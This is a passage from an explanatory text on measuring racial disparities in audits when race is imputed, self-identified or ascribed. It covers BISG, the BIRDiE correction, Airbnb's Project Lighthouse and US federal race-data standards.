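To see what happens in real data, they took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, and gave each one the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. They also imputed each voter's race with BIFSG, the formula that uses first name, surname and address, and kept only the most likely category. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters, in dollars:

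| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Imputed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

For the "mixing alone" column, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's self-reported group, then compared the imputed groups. This removes any link between the errors and the premiums, leaving only the effect of mixing, and every gap shrinks.

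BIFSG labelled 379,681 voters Black, of whom 280,480 called themselves Black and 82,036 called themselves white. Weighting the averages for the self-reported groups by these counts, and by those for the smaller groups, gives voters labelled Black an average $2.08 above that of voters who called themselves white. But BIFSG also gave the white label to 140,072 voters who called themselves Black. This and the other errors raise the average for voters labelled white by $0.37, so the gap between the two labelled groups is $1.71.

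With the actual premiums, the Asian and Hispanic gaps were still smaller under imputed race than under self-reported race, but the Black gap was 29% larger. This is probably because address affects both the imputed label and the premium. BIFSG tends to give people the label of their area's majority, and premiums were generally higher in areas with more Black residents. After Xin and colleagues controlled for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black gap was $1.74 by self-reported race and $2.27 by imputed race. The other groups' gaps hardly differed between the two labels.

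These distortions may differ in size elsewhere. The premiums are averages for an area, not quotes to individuals, so race can be related to them only through ZIP code, age and gender. That makes the link between address and outcome unusually strong. In an audit of individual decisions, the mixture effect might dominate instead.

Xin and colleagues also proved that random errors must reduce the overall variation between groups if the mistakes balance, with as many Black people labelled white as white people labelled Black. They describe the North Carolina errors as comparatively balanced, but the two counts, 140,072 and 82,036, differ considerably, so the proof applies only approximately.

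### When imputed race exaggerates or understates a gap

After regulators used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, critics said the formula exaggerated racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines when this happens. It compares fractional counting with threshold labelling, which drops anyone who doesn't reach the threshold for any group.

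Their example has two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The high-income one has 70 white and 30 Black residents, and the low-income one has 30 white and 70 Black residents. The auditor knows only where each person lives. With a threshold of 50%, everyone in the high-income area counts as white and everyone in the low-income area as Black. The first two policies below are theirs, and the other two extend the example:

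| Lending policy | Approved in high-income area (white, Black) | Approved in low-income area (white, Black) | True gap | Gap with threshold | Gap with fractional counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only income matters | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Income matters and Black applicants have an advantage | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Income matters and white applicants have an advantage | 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
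| Only race matters | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 20 | 8 | 3 |

Under the first policy, the threshold method counts 30 approved Black applicants as white and 30 rejected white applicants as Black. Both mistakes widen the gap. Under the last policy, income has no effect and the mistakes mix the groups, as the receptionist's random errors do, so the gap shrinks.

Chen and colleagues proved that the threshold method overestimates the gap if four conditions hold, with at least one of them strictly:

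1. Among people labelled white, the Black people do at least as well as the white people.
2. Among people labelled Black, the white people do no better than the Black people.
3. White people who are labelled white do at least as well as other white people.
4. Black people who are labelled Black do no better than other Black people.

The first two concern differences between racial groups in similar areas, and the last two concern differences between areas. If all four are reversed, the method underestimates the gap. When some lead to overestimation and others to underestimation, as under the third policy, the result depends on which effects are larger. A high threshold usually gives more weight to the differences between areas, which makes overestimation more likely.

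Fractional counting has only one source of error, so the direction of the error is easier to predict. It understates the gap if white people do better than Black people with the same name and address, and overstates it if they do worse. It is correct if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same name and address.

Chen and colleagues checked this on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included self-reported race. They estimated race from the census tract alone because the public data leave out surnames. The threshold method exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and fractional counting understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse and increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63%. They caution that a low threshold is not necessarily safer,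 because its error was smaller only because two larger errors happened to offset each other.

### Small-business loans and the 43% figure

*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) examined small-business loan applications made through Lendio, an online loan marketplace, between 2017 and 2019. With BISG labels, lenders approved 7.0% of applications from Black business owners and 8.3% of the others, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. With the researchers' preferred label, the rates were 6.2% and 8.5%, a gap of 2.3 points, so BISG understated the gap by 43%.

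Lendio's data contained no race labels, so the researchers found the applicants' photographs, mostly on LinkedIn, and trained a model to classify each face as Black or not Black. They then reviewed the results by hand, using other information from the profile when a photograph was not enough. The 43% therefore comes from comparing imputed race with a form of ascribed race, not self-identified race.

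Greenwald and colleagues did have self-identified race for a second dataset, on loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic relief scheme. The image-based label had a correlation of 0.87 with the borrower's own answer, while a label drawn from the BISG probabilities had a correlation of 0.37. But those data include only loans that were made, so they can't be used to measure an approval gap. The understatement might well be similar with self-identified race, but the researchers didn't measure it. About 7% of borrowers are Black under each of the image-based and self-identified labels, so even a correlation of 0.87 means that roughly one in eight people who are Black under one label are not Black under the other.

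The approval rates for each combination of labels show where the understatement comes from:

| Image-based label | BISG label | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 5.6% |
| Black | Not Black | 6.7% |
| Not Black | Black | 8.7% |
| Not Black | Not Black | 8.5% |

Approval follows the image-based label much more closely than the BISG label. People whom BISG wrongly adds to the Black group have a high approval rate, and those it wrongly leaves out have a low one, so the Black approval rate looks higher under BISG than it is. The researchers assigned each application a BISG label at random, in proportion to the probabilities BISG gave for each race. On average, this gives the same result as fractional counting, which Chen and colleagues had shown understates this kind of gap.

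These figures do not prove that lenders discriminated by appearance. The researchers could not see the applicants' credit risk, and they had to infer that a lender had rejected an application when Lendio sent it on to further lenders. They also found usable photographs for only 11,190 of about 161,000 firms. Even if no lender saw an applicant's face, the image-based label may predict approval because it is closer to self-identified race, which is related to wealth and credit history.

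If a regulator measures race with BISG, a lender can improve its figures by approving more people with high BISG probabilities, whether or not they are Black. In the study's model, fitted to the Lendio data, the lender equalises approval rates by BISG at about 8.1%. The rates by image-based race are then 8.2% and 7.2%, which leaves about a quarter of the original gap. The Black applicants whom BISG misses tend to live in richer areas and have more education, so the choice of label also affects which Black applicants benefit from regulation.

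### How much the data can establish

Any single estimate of the gap depends on an assumption about the errors, so an auditor can instead calculate every gap that is consistent with the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows how to do this when one dataset contains the decisions, another contains race, and the two share only information such as surname or address.

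Within each area, the auditor knows the share of people approved and the share who are white, but not how the two overlap. The share who are both white and approved must lie between these limits:

- at least approved share + white share − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- at most the smaller of the approved share and the white share

Suppose a town has two areas of 100 people each, and a lender approves 60 people in the first and 40 in the second. If the first area has 70 white and 30 Hispanic residents, the lender approved between 30 and 60 of its white residents. If the second has 30 white and 70 Hispanic residents, the lender approved between 0 and 30 of its white residents. The town's white approval rate is therefore between 30% and 90%. Since the lender approved 100 people in total, the Hispanic rate is 100% minus the white rate, which puts it between 10% and 70%.

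| White residents in the two areas | White approval rate | Hispanic approval rate | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | 30% to 90% | 70% to 10% | −40 to +80 points |
| 95 and 5 | 55% to 65% | 45% to 35% | +10 to +30 points |

The threshold method would give a gap of 20 points in both towns. In the first town, the data are consistent with a large advantage for either group. In the second, segregation is so strong that the auditor can almost tell a person's race from their address, and can be sure that white applicants did better.

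Kallus and colleagues proved that the gap remains uncertain however many applicants the data covers, unless the shared information perfectly predicts either race or the outcome, or the auditor adds an assumption. The same is true of the equal opportunity gap. The range of possible gaps was wide in their own mortgage study, where the shared information was location and income, but narrow in a study of the drug warfarin that used genetic information.

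Reporting a wide range keeps the auditor from presenting an assumption as a finding, though it may frustrate a regulator who wants one number. The auditor can narrow the range by obtaining race labels for some of the people affected by the decisions under review, because those labels show directly how race and approval overlap.

### The BIRDiE correction

An auditor can also replace the assumption behind fractional counting with a more plausible one. Fractional counting is correct only if race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics. This is implausible for most outcomes, because race is related to wealth, schooling and treatment by others even among neighbours with the same surname.

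*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) proposed Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE). The method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other characteristics. Under this assumption, otherwise similar white neighbours named Smith and Thomas would have the same chance of approval, but a white Smith and a Black Smith could have different chances.

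An invented example with two surnames in one neighbourhood shows how this helps. Of 100 people with the first surname, 90 are white and 10 are Black, and the lender approves 58. Of 100 people with the second, 40 are white and 60 are Black, and the lender approves 48. If w and b are the approval rates for white and Black people:

0.9w + 0.1b = 0.58

0.4w + 0.6b = 0.48

The solution is w = 60% and b = 40%, a gap of 20 points. Fractional counting gives 54.9% and 49.4%, a gap of 5.5 points, because it assumes the lender approved white and Black people with the same surname at the same rate. Real data contain thousands of surnames and some very small groups, so BIRDiE fits a statistical model that keeps every estimated rate between 0% and 100%.

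McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on the North Carolina voter file by estimating how much more likely Black voters were than white voters to register as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 points. Fractional counting with BISG gave 24.1 points, while BIRDiE gave 48.5, reducing the error by 80%.

The method suits party registration, since people don't choose a party because of their surname. The assumption fails when a decision-maker discriminates by name, as a recruiter reading CVs might. It can also fail when a racial category combines people from different countries. If Asian Americans of Indian and Vietnamese origin have different incomes, their surnames will predict loan approval even within the category "Asian". McCartan and colleagues offer ways to adjust for such problems once the auditor has recognised them.

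For an algorithm, fractional counting may be the better choice. An algorithm gives people with identical inputs the same decision whatever their race, so the condition for fractional counting holds if the race probabilities take account of all those inputs. Ordinary BISG probabilities don't do this when a lending model also uses income and past debts. The auditor would need a well-calibrated model that predicts race from all the inputs, much like the probes described earlier. Even then, fractional counting is only guaranteed to work for selection rates. It could still mismeasure the equal opportunity gap, because whether a person would repay can depend on information the algorithm never received.

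Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) present a newer, simpler method in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*. It uses ordinary regression with race probabilities based on surnames alone, adjusted for the applicant's income group. On 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for fractional counting with standard probabilities. The test was partly synthetic, so it is weaker evidence that the method would work on real applicants than the voter file is. All three researchers work for Stratyfy, a New York company.

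### A noisy label and a different label

All these corrections assume that the auditor wants one label and has an imperfect measure of it. If the question concerns self-identified race, BISG is a noisy measure, and so are hospital records in which clerks sometimes click the wrong box. Correcting for these errors brings the result closer to what the auditor would have found with people's own answers.

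A label assigned by someone else may accurately measure how an applicant was perceived, even if it differs from how the applicant identifies. In the employer example with linked errors, the receptionist's entries correctly record which applicants looked Hispanic to her or him. If the auditor wants to know whether the employer treated people differently according to how they looked, the 28.6-point gap needs no correction for the 240 people who call themselves Hispanic.

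Correcting the perceived-race gap for random labeling errors would make the audit less accurate. An auditor who did this would divide 28.6 by 0.714 and report a gap of 40 points, when the gap is 28.6 points by perceived race and 15 points by self-identified race. The 40-point figure doesn't describe any actual group of applicants.

Even a perfect estimate of selection rates by self-identified race would not measure how selection varies with perceived race. If BIRDiE recovered the self-identified rates exactly, it would report 60% and 45%. It could not detect that the rate fell to 30% for Hispanic applicants who looked Hispanic, because BISG's census tables contain no information about how people look to others.

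The same label, such as the traffic officer's entry for Dana Reyes, can therefore be noisy for one purpose and correct for another. Greenwald and colleagues call disagreements between BISG and their benchmark "false positives" and "false negatives", but they regard the labels as capturing different dimensions of race, and none of them as the truth in a fundamental sense. Their 43% is therefore a measurement error only if the question is how approval varies with the race a photograph suggests.

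### Reporting results under both labels

An auditor who has two labels, or can collect a second one for a sample, can report them in the following way:

1. Before calculating anything, write down which label the question calls for and who assigned each of the available ones.
2. Count the people in every combination of the two labels, along with how many of them the system selected. For equal opportunity, make a separate table for qualified people.
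3. Calculate the selection-rate ratio and the equal opportunity gap under each label for the same people. Report how many people lack one of the labels and whether their outcomes differ from the rest.
4. Compare outcomes among people who chose the same category but whom others recorded differently. If the rates differ by more than chance would produce, the disagreement between the labels is linked to the outcome.
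5. Correct a label only if it is a noisy measure of the one the question calls for, and state the assumption behind the correction next to the result.
6. If race is imputed, give the results for fractional counting and for several thresholds, together with the range of gaps that the data allow.
7. If the results under the two labels differ, report both. An average of the two would answer neither question.

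For the fourth step, the selection rates in the employer example are 30% of 160 people and 55% of 240 people, all of whom call themselves Hispanic. The difference of 25 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 35 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The selection-rate ratio of 0.75 is less certain. Its interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.85, which includes the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, so the auditor should not base the conclusion on whether the ratio is above or below that threshold.

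A range can also be useful when the labels are probabilities and no true labels exist. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest assuming different amounts of error and reporting how much the result changes. Suppose a system accepted 150 of 200 qualified applicants, and the race probabilities imply that 60 of those accepted and 20 of the 50 rejected were Hispanic. The acceptance rate for Hispanic applicants would be 75%. If the probabilities could be too high or too low by up to 10 percentage points on average in each group, the true number of Hispanic applicants could be anywhere from 45 to 75 among those accepted and from 15 to 25 among those rejected. Their acceptance rate would then be between 64% and 83%.

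The main findings of the employer's audit fit in a short paragraph:

The selection-rate ratio for Hispanic applicants was 0.75 when we classified applicants by their own answers and 0.51 when we used the race that a receptionist recorded on sight. Among applicants who called themselves Hispanic, the system selected 30% of those recorded as Hispanic and 55% of those recorded as white. The receptionist recorded race before the system made its decisions. We have not adjusted these figures for qualifications.

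## Which label fits which kind of discrimination

When an audit gives different results under self-identified and ascribed race, as the hypothetical employer's did, the auditor has to decide which label is relevant to the complaint. *How Racial Measures Affect the Estimation of Racial Inequality* (Rademakers and van Hoorn, 2024) and *A Roadmap for Inequality Research* (Williams-Baron and Saperstein, 2026) both argue that there is no single correct label and that researchers should choose one by asking how the harm would come about.

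### The matching argument

Suppose a landlord turns away people who look Black to him. The harm depends on what he sees, so the auditor needs a label from someone who saw roughly the same thing. How the applicants identify matters only as far as it affects their appearance or behaviour.

A credit model, by contrast, doesn't use applicants' appearance, but it may still give Black applicants lower scores because their parents had less wealth to pass on. Self-identification may be the better label here. According to *Capturing Complexity in the United States* (2012), it reflects personal history, ancestry and socialisation, while other people's classifications draw largely on appearance.

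A sensor that shines light on the skin responds to neither. Its errors depend on pigment, so the auditor should measure skin tone.

Even in the landlord's case, the ascribed label is only a stand-in for how the landlord perceived the person's race. The annotator's opinion didn't cause the refusal, so the label is useful only if the annotator had similar information to the landlord and would classify people in a similar way.

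Researchers can test this argument by checking whether outcomes that depend on other people's reactions follow ascribed race when the two labels disagree.

### Surveys that hold both labels

Penner and Saperstein (2015), in *Disentangling the Effects of Racial Self-identification and Classification by Others*, tested this with arrests. They used the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, a US survey that records both how young people identify and how others classify them. The odds of a later arrest were nearly three times as high for people whom others classified as Black, even if they did not identify as Black themselves. Among people whom others did not see as Black, identifying as Black had no effect. (Tripling the odds would raise a 5% chance of arrest to about 14%.)

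This is what the matching argument predicts, since police officers react to the person they see. But the result depends on people whose two labels disagree. There are probably few of them, and other differences between them and everyone else could explain the result.

Rademakers and van Hoorn studied economic outcomes in another survey, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979. They compared self-identified race and the race an interviewer assigned, each measured in youth and again in adulthood, for up to 6,670 people. The share of observations classified as "Person of Color" ranged from 30.7% with the interviewer's label in adulthood to 38.4% with self-identification in youth. Racial gaps in income, home ownership and employment were always largest with the interviewer's adult label and smallest with self-identification in youth. The home ownership gap was more than 40% larger with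 the interviewer's adult label than with self-identification in youth.

Discrimination by appearance would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency among interviewers to see better-off people as white. Rademakers and van Hoorn found signs of this tendency, as Saperstein and Penner had in their work on racial fluidity. The tendency seems to explain only part of the difference, because most of the variation was between self-identified and assigned race rather than between youth and adulthood.

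A larger gap does not make a label better, because an auditor who picked the label with the largest gap would be choosing the audit's result.

Williams-Baron and Saperstein instead asked which label predicts outcomes best. Using the same survey, they tried 29 ways of coding four race measures and tested them on wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline, separately for women and men. They compared the results with two scores, for which lower is better:

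AIC = 2m − 2 ln L

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

Here m is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of people, and L measures how well the model fits the data. Both scores penalise complexity, but BIC penalises it more. With the 6,049 women in the school discipline analysis, each extra quantity adds a penalty of 2 points to AIC and 8.7 to BIC.

Some version of self-identification had the best AIC in all ten comparisons, but the interviewers' observations had the best BIC for wages, salary, school discipline and men's depression. Most of the winning self-identification measures had 17 or 18 variables for detailed origins such as German or Puerto Rican, while the interviewers could choose only Black, White or Other. The reversal is weak evidence about how harm occurs, because which measure did best depended partly on how heavily the score penalised extra variables.

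The survey's default race variable always did worse than the best alternative, by between 11 and 71 points. Its makers had combined interviewers' observations, the father's race, the language spoken at home and the family surname, and had told interviewers to code Filipino descent as Hispanic. A company whose "race" column combines several sources has a similar problem, because the column doesn't match any one process.

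### Using two measures together

*Making the Most of Multiple Measures* (Saperstein, Kizer and Penner, 2016) presents four ways to use two dimensions of race in one study, ranging from tests of specific hypotheses to exploratory description. A researcher with a hypothesis about police perceptions, for instance, can focus on people whose two labels differ. A researcher doing exploratory work could treat each combination of labels as a separate group, such as "identifies as Black, seen as Hispanic". That would describe Dana accurately but leave many groups very small.

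Another option is to put both labels in one regression. Williams-Baron and Saperstein found that this clearly improved AIC in eight of their ten comparisons but improved BIC in only three. They advise first checking whether the labels are too closely correlated for the regression to separate their effects.

Williams-Baron and Saperstein's main example is school discipline among women. With self-identification alone, the model predicted that 29.2% of women who identified as Black had been suspended or expelled. When they added the interviewers' observations, that estimate fell to 21.9%, and the model gave a separate estimate of 25.4% for women whom interviewers always saw as Black. They conclude that teachers' perceptions of pupils' race probably play an important role.

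This evidence is weaker than the arrest result. Adding the second label improved AIC by only 5 points and worsened BIC by 88. The interviewers were not the teachers, and they recorded most of their observations after 1980, when the school discipline data end. A suspension could have changed a woman's later life in ways that affected how interviewers saw her.

### Names and faces: Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

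Airbnb built an audit around perceived race after Black travellers reported that hosts had turned them away. It launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 with Color Of Change, a racial justice organisation. Airbnb tells users that it studies perceived race because people discriminate based on what they perceive, whether or not they are right.

Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, describe the method:

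1. Airbnb counts how many booking requests from each US guest hosts accepted and rejected.
2. It blurs the counts until several guests share every combination. In the paper's example, one guest has one acceptance and one rejection, and another has one acceptance and two rejections. Both become "1 acceptance, 1.5 rejections". Airbnb drops a guest with 11 acceptances because nobody else is similar.
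3. It sends each guest's first name and profile photo to an outside partner under a random row number. Airbnb encrypts the file so that it can't reopen it and trace the numbers back to accounts.
4. People working for the partner judge each guest's race. The rules forbid them to use software for this.
5. Airbnb joins the labels to the blurred counts. If all the guests with identical counts have the same label, it changes one at random, so that nobody can infer a guest's race from the counts.
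6. It removes the row numbers, compares the groups and deletes the data after 30 days.

The team considered BISG but judged it too inaccurate for this purpose.

Anonymising the data makes real effects look slightly smaller. The team used 400,000 booking requests to simulate a product change that narrowed the racial gap by one percentage point. When at least five guests shared each combination of counts, the minimum the team chose, the measured effect was on average 3.4% too small. With at least 100, it was 11.3% too small.

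The rate Airbnb publishes is the booking success rate, the share of reservation attempts that end in a confirmed booking. Airbnb released the 2021 figures in December 2022, based on a random sample of 750,000 requests. The 2023 figures come from Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), which repeats the 2021 rates for white and Black guests:

| | Perceived as white | Perceived as Black | Gap | Failure rate, Black ÷ white |
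|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 2.7 points | 8.6/5.9 = 1.46 |
| 2023 | 96.2% | 94.8% | 1.4 points | 5.2/3.8 = 1.37 |

These are still the newest rates, as the company's web page, Airbnb's *Fighting discrimination and making travel more open to all* (2024), presents no later report. Guests perceived as Asian or Latino fell in between in both years. (The 2022 announcement gives 94.4% for Latino guests, but the later report and Fortune (2022) give 93.4%, so the higher figure is probably a typing error.)

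Airbnb says the gap in booking success between Black and white guests nearly halved, which is true in percentage points. The relative improvement is smaller. Guests perceived as Black failed to get a booking 46% more often than white guests in 2021 and 37% more often in 2023. The selection-rate ratio was 0.97 in 2021, far above the four-fifths line, but that rule of thumb is of little use when nearly everyone succeeds.

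### What Project Lighthouse can detect

The booking success rate combines hosts' decisions with bookings that no host decides. Most reservations go through Instant Book, which confirms the guest immediately (Skift, 2022). For the rest, the host has 24 hours to accept.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that in 2021 Instant Book handled 60% of each group's requests and all of them succeeded. The published rates would then imply that hosts accepted 85.3% of the remaining requests from white guests and 78.5% of those from Black guests, a gap of 6.8 points, compared with 2.7 points across all requests. If Instant Book's share then rose to 75% and hosts behaved as before, the overall rates would be 96.3% for white guests and 94.6% for Black guests, very close to the real figures for 2023.

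The improvement could therefore have happened without any host becoming less biased, though it is still progress for guests who get a room. Airbnb credits wider access to Instant Book and more prominent reminders about pending requests, among other changes.

Part of the gap may also have causes other than hosts' bias. Guests with reviews succeed in booking more often, and Airbnb found that guests perceived as Black or Latino had fewer reviews. The design shows that guests perceived as Black do worse, but not how much of the difference is due to discrimination. It is better at testing remedies. If Airbnb randomly gives some hosts a new feature, it can compare the racial gap among those hosts with the gap among the others.

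Averages also can't settle an individual complaint, such as the lawsuit reported in *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent* (Michelle, 2026). Because the rate only covers bookings up to confirmation, it would miss a host who accepts a guest, sees the photo and then cancels.

### Whether annotators see what hosts see

Since 2018, Airbnb has hidden a guest's photo until the host accepts, so hosts see the guest's first name but not their face when they decide. Annotators see both, so they will probably assign a race to a guest named Dana even though a host can infer little about Dana's race from the name.

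The label matched what hosts saw more closely before 2018. If hosts now react to names alone, the group perceived as Black will include both guests whose names reveal their race and guests whose names do not, so the effect of names will look smaller than it is. A second set of labels based on first names alone would be closer to what hosts see. Basu and colleagues planned to test how annotators' judgements change without the first name or with altered faces, but removing the photo entirely would be the more relevant test.

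Auditors can still use the photo-based label to measure the effect of hiding guests' photos. Airbnb found that hiding them narrowed the gap by less than half a percentage point, or about a fifth of its size at the time. Most of the gap therefore did not depend on hosts seeing a guest's face before they decided.

### Harm passed down through families and neighbourhoods

A person who looks white to strangers can still inherit the effects of discrimination. Suppose lenders refused mortgages to Dana's Black grandparents, who then had no house to leave to Dana's mother. Dana has less savings as a result, so a credit model gives Dana a lower score. Dana's own answer, "Black", would preserve the link between that score and the earlier discrimination, which a clerk would hide by recording Dana as white or Hispanic.

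Self-identification also captures differences that observers can't see. In Williams-Baron and Saperstein's analysis of women's wages, women who reported Cuban origin earned the most and those who reported Mexican origin earned the least. Splitting "Hispanic" by origin improved AIC in eight of ten comparisons that used the 1979 answers.

But the lenders reacted to how Dana's grandparents looked or where they lived, so self-identification is not the cause here either. A recent immigrant may identify as Black though no American lender ever refused their family a mortgage, and someone whose family was refused may identify as white. Williams-Baron and Saperstein suggest using ancestry as well as identity to study inherited disadvantage, and an auditor could also ask about parents' race or wealth.

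The survey evidence for the matching argument is thin for inherited harm, and no result there is as clear as the arrest study is for perceived race. Home ownership depends heavily on family wealth, yet Rademakers and van Hoorn found the largest gap in ownership when they used the interviewer's label. This doesn't refute the argument, since sellers and lenders may also react to appearance.

### When a sensor responds to skin

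A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much gets through. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, also absorbs light, and the device can overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. A hospital system that uses the readings to decide who needs treatment may miss patients who are dangerously short of oxygen.

In this invented example, the device misses the problem in 12% of patients with dark skin, 4% of those with medium skin and 2% of those with light skin:

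| Patients' race | Dark skin | Medium skin | Light skin | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 40% | 0% | 8.8% |
| South Asian | 30% | 50% | 20% | 6.0% |
| White | 0% | 5% | 95% | 2.1% |

An audit by race would detect a problem but underestimate it for the patients most at risk. The device misses 12% of cases among dark-skinned South Asian patients, twice the average for South Asian patients overall. To fix the device, an engineer needs the miss rates by skin tone.

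Skin tone has to be measured in a way that suits the sensor. A profile photo is a poor source because lighting changes how dark the skin looks, and a reading from the forehead may not match the finger. The hospital can't use skin tone in place of race for every purpose. A nurse who takes Black patients' symptoms less seriously may be reacting to hair, speech or a surname as well as skin colour. The hospital also needs race labels to find out which communities experience most of the device's errors.

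### A model that learns from people's decisions

Many systems combine these processes. Suppose a school district trains a model on past suspensions to predict which pupils will misbehave. Teachers saw the pupils they suspended, but the model receives only each pupil's neighbourhood.

In this invented district, pupils all behave alike. Teachers suspend 15% of those they see as Black and 5% of the others:

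| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils seen as Black | 80 | 20 |
| Other pupils | 20 | 80 |
| Suspension rate, and so the model's risk score | 13% | 7% |

The gap by perceived race is 10 percentage points in the teachers' decisions but only 3.6 points in the model's scores (11.8% against 8.2%), because the model gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same score. The model has spread the discrimination across the neighbourhood rather than removing it. The 20 pupils in A whom teachers do not see as Black now have a score of 13%, although teachers suspended only 5% of such pupils.

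Ascribed race is the right label for the training data, ideally as the teachers perceived it. Self-identified race may capture more in the scores. If everyone in A identified as Black and nobody in B did, the gap would be 6 points. If a teacher reads a pupil's score before deciding what to do, the auditor needs ascribed race again for that decision.

### The case for self-identification as the default

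Consent is one good reason an organisation may have to prefer self-identified race, even when ascribed race is closer to the cause of the discrimination. People who fill in a form decide whether to disclose their race and how to describe it. Airbnb, by contrast, includes eligible US users in its audit unless they turn off a setting, so a stranger may judge someone's race without that person knowing.

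Airbnb can point out that it severs the link between label and account and uses the results only to fight discrimination. Those safeguards limit misuse, but they don't amount to consent or remove every risk. Basu and colleagues themselves rated it highly likely that someone at the outside partner could match profile photos to public ones and learn how annotators had classified particular people.

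A second reason is dignity, because ascription overrides what people say about themselves. Multiracial people like Dana have the most to lose. Self-identification lets them choose several categories, which can also improve the analysis. In all ten of Williams-Baron and Saperstein's comparisons, at least one version that counted people in every category they chose had a better AIC than the versions that put multiracial people in one group.

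Defenders of ascribed race can answer that the label records how others see a person, not what the person is, and that refusing to record those perceptions may protect people who discriminate. This answer is persuasive if the report uses the words "perceived as Black", as Airbnb's does, and if the organisation never copies the label into the person's file.

A more practical reason to use self-identified race is that governments mostly collect race data this way, so an employer can compare its applicants' answers with census figures for the local population. It has no equivalent figures for how strangers would classify that population.

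### The case against it, and a compromise

The most obvious weakness of self-identification is non-response, which left LinkedIn with a small and unrepresentative sample. Asking everyone when they apply, and explaining why, might raise the response rate. Labels assigned by others leave fewer gaps, though Airbnb's annotators still needed an "other/unknown" category.

The other objection is that self-identified race may differ from the race the discriminator perceived. An audit that uses self-identified race will still usually detect a large disparity between Black and white people, but it is less reliable for groups whose self-identified and perceived race often differ, such as Hispanic and multiracial people. The arrest study shows that this mismatch can matter even for Black people.

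The Economic Policy Institute's *Advancing anti-racist economic research and policy* proposes that surveys of Hispanic Americans keep self-identification but add more objective indicators of racial background. Something similar would work for most audits. An organisation would ask everyone to report their own race, and collect perceived race or skin tone for a sample when it suspects that people or sensors are reacting to appearance. This limits how many people are classified by strangers, but the sample has to be large enough to include people whose self-reported and assigned labels differ.

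| How the harm occurs | Example | Label that fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reacts to a face | A landlord meets an applicant | Ascribed race, from observers who see what the landlord sees | Observers may classify people differently from the landlord |
| Someone reacts to a name | An Airbnb host reads a first name | Ascribed race, judged from the name alone | Names also suggest class and birthplace |
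| Disadvantage builds up in families or neighbourhoods | A credit model rewards inherited wealth | Self-identified race, with ancestry or parents' race if available | Non-response, and identity may not match family history |
| A sensor responds to light | A pulse oximeter overestimates oxygen | Measured skin tone | Misses reactions to other features |
| A model learns from people's decisions | A school model trained on suspensions | Ascribed race for the training data, self-identified race for the scores | Needs two labels for the same people, one of them from the past |
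| No particular process is suspected | Routine monitoring of a hiring system | Self-identified race | Can miss discrimination based on appearance |

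## What laws and official standards require

An auditor cannot always choose the label that best fits the suspected harm, because the law may decide how an organisation records race or forbid it to ask. The main rules also differ in what happens when someone gives no answer:

| Rule | Label | If the person gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| US federal data standard | Self-identified | A relative, an existing record or an observer can supply it |
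| US employer reports | Self-identified | Employment records or an observer can supply it |
| US mortgage applications | Self-identified | The lender judges by sight or surname if they meet in person |
| Most other US lending | None, as lenders generally may not ask | Does not arise |
| New York City hiring audits | Race on record, not imputed | The audit leaves the person out of its ratios |
| Insurance testing in Colorado and New York | Imputed race allowed | Does not arise if race is imputed |
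| EU AI Act | Not specified | No duty to answer |
| British stop and search | Self-defined, plus the officer's view if different | The officer's view remains |
| Brazilian federal job quotas | Self-declared, then checked by appearance | No quota place |

### The US federal standard

Federal agencies collect race data under Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 1977. As Finlay and colleagues explain, the 1997 version made self-identification the preferred method but allowed an observer to assign race where that was more practical, for example when a coroner records the race of a dead person. The directive does not bind state and local police, courts or prisons. Finlay and colleagues cite a review of 13 states in which only one prison department recorded race as the directive specifies.

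OMB's 1997 standards used separate questions for race and Hispanic ethnicity. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic reported no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. OMB (2024) therefore combined the two questions into one, with the instruction to select all that apply. It also added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category for people whom agencies had previously counted as white.

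Forms must not include a "prefer not to respond" box, although answering is nearly always voluntary. An auditor therefore can't tell whether someone who left the question blank declined to answer or overlooked it. For statistical surveys, agencies must record how they collected race and how they filled in missing answers. This record is similar to the provenance note that Benthall and Haynes proposed, but the directive does not require one for each person's label.

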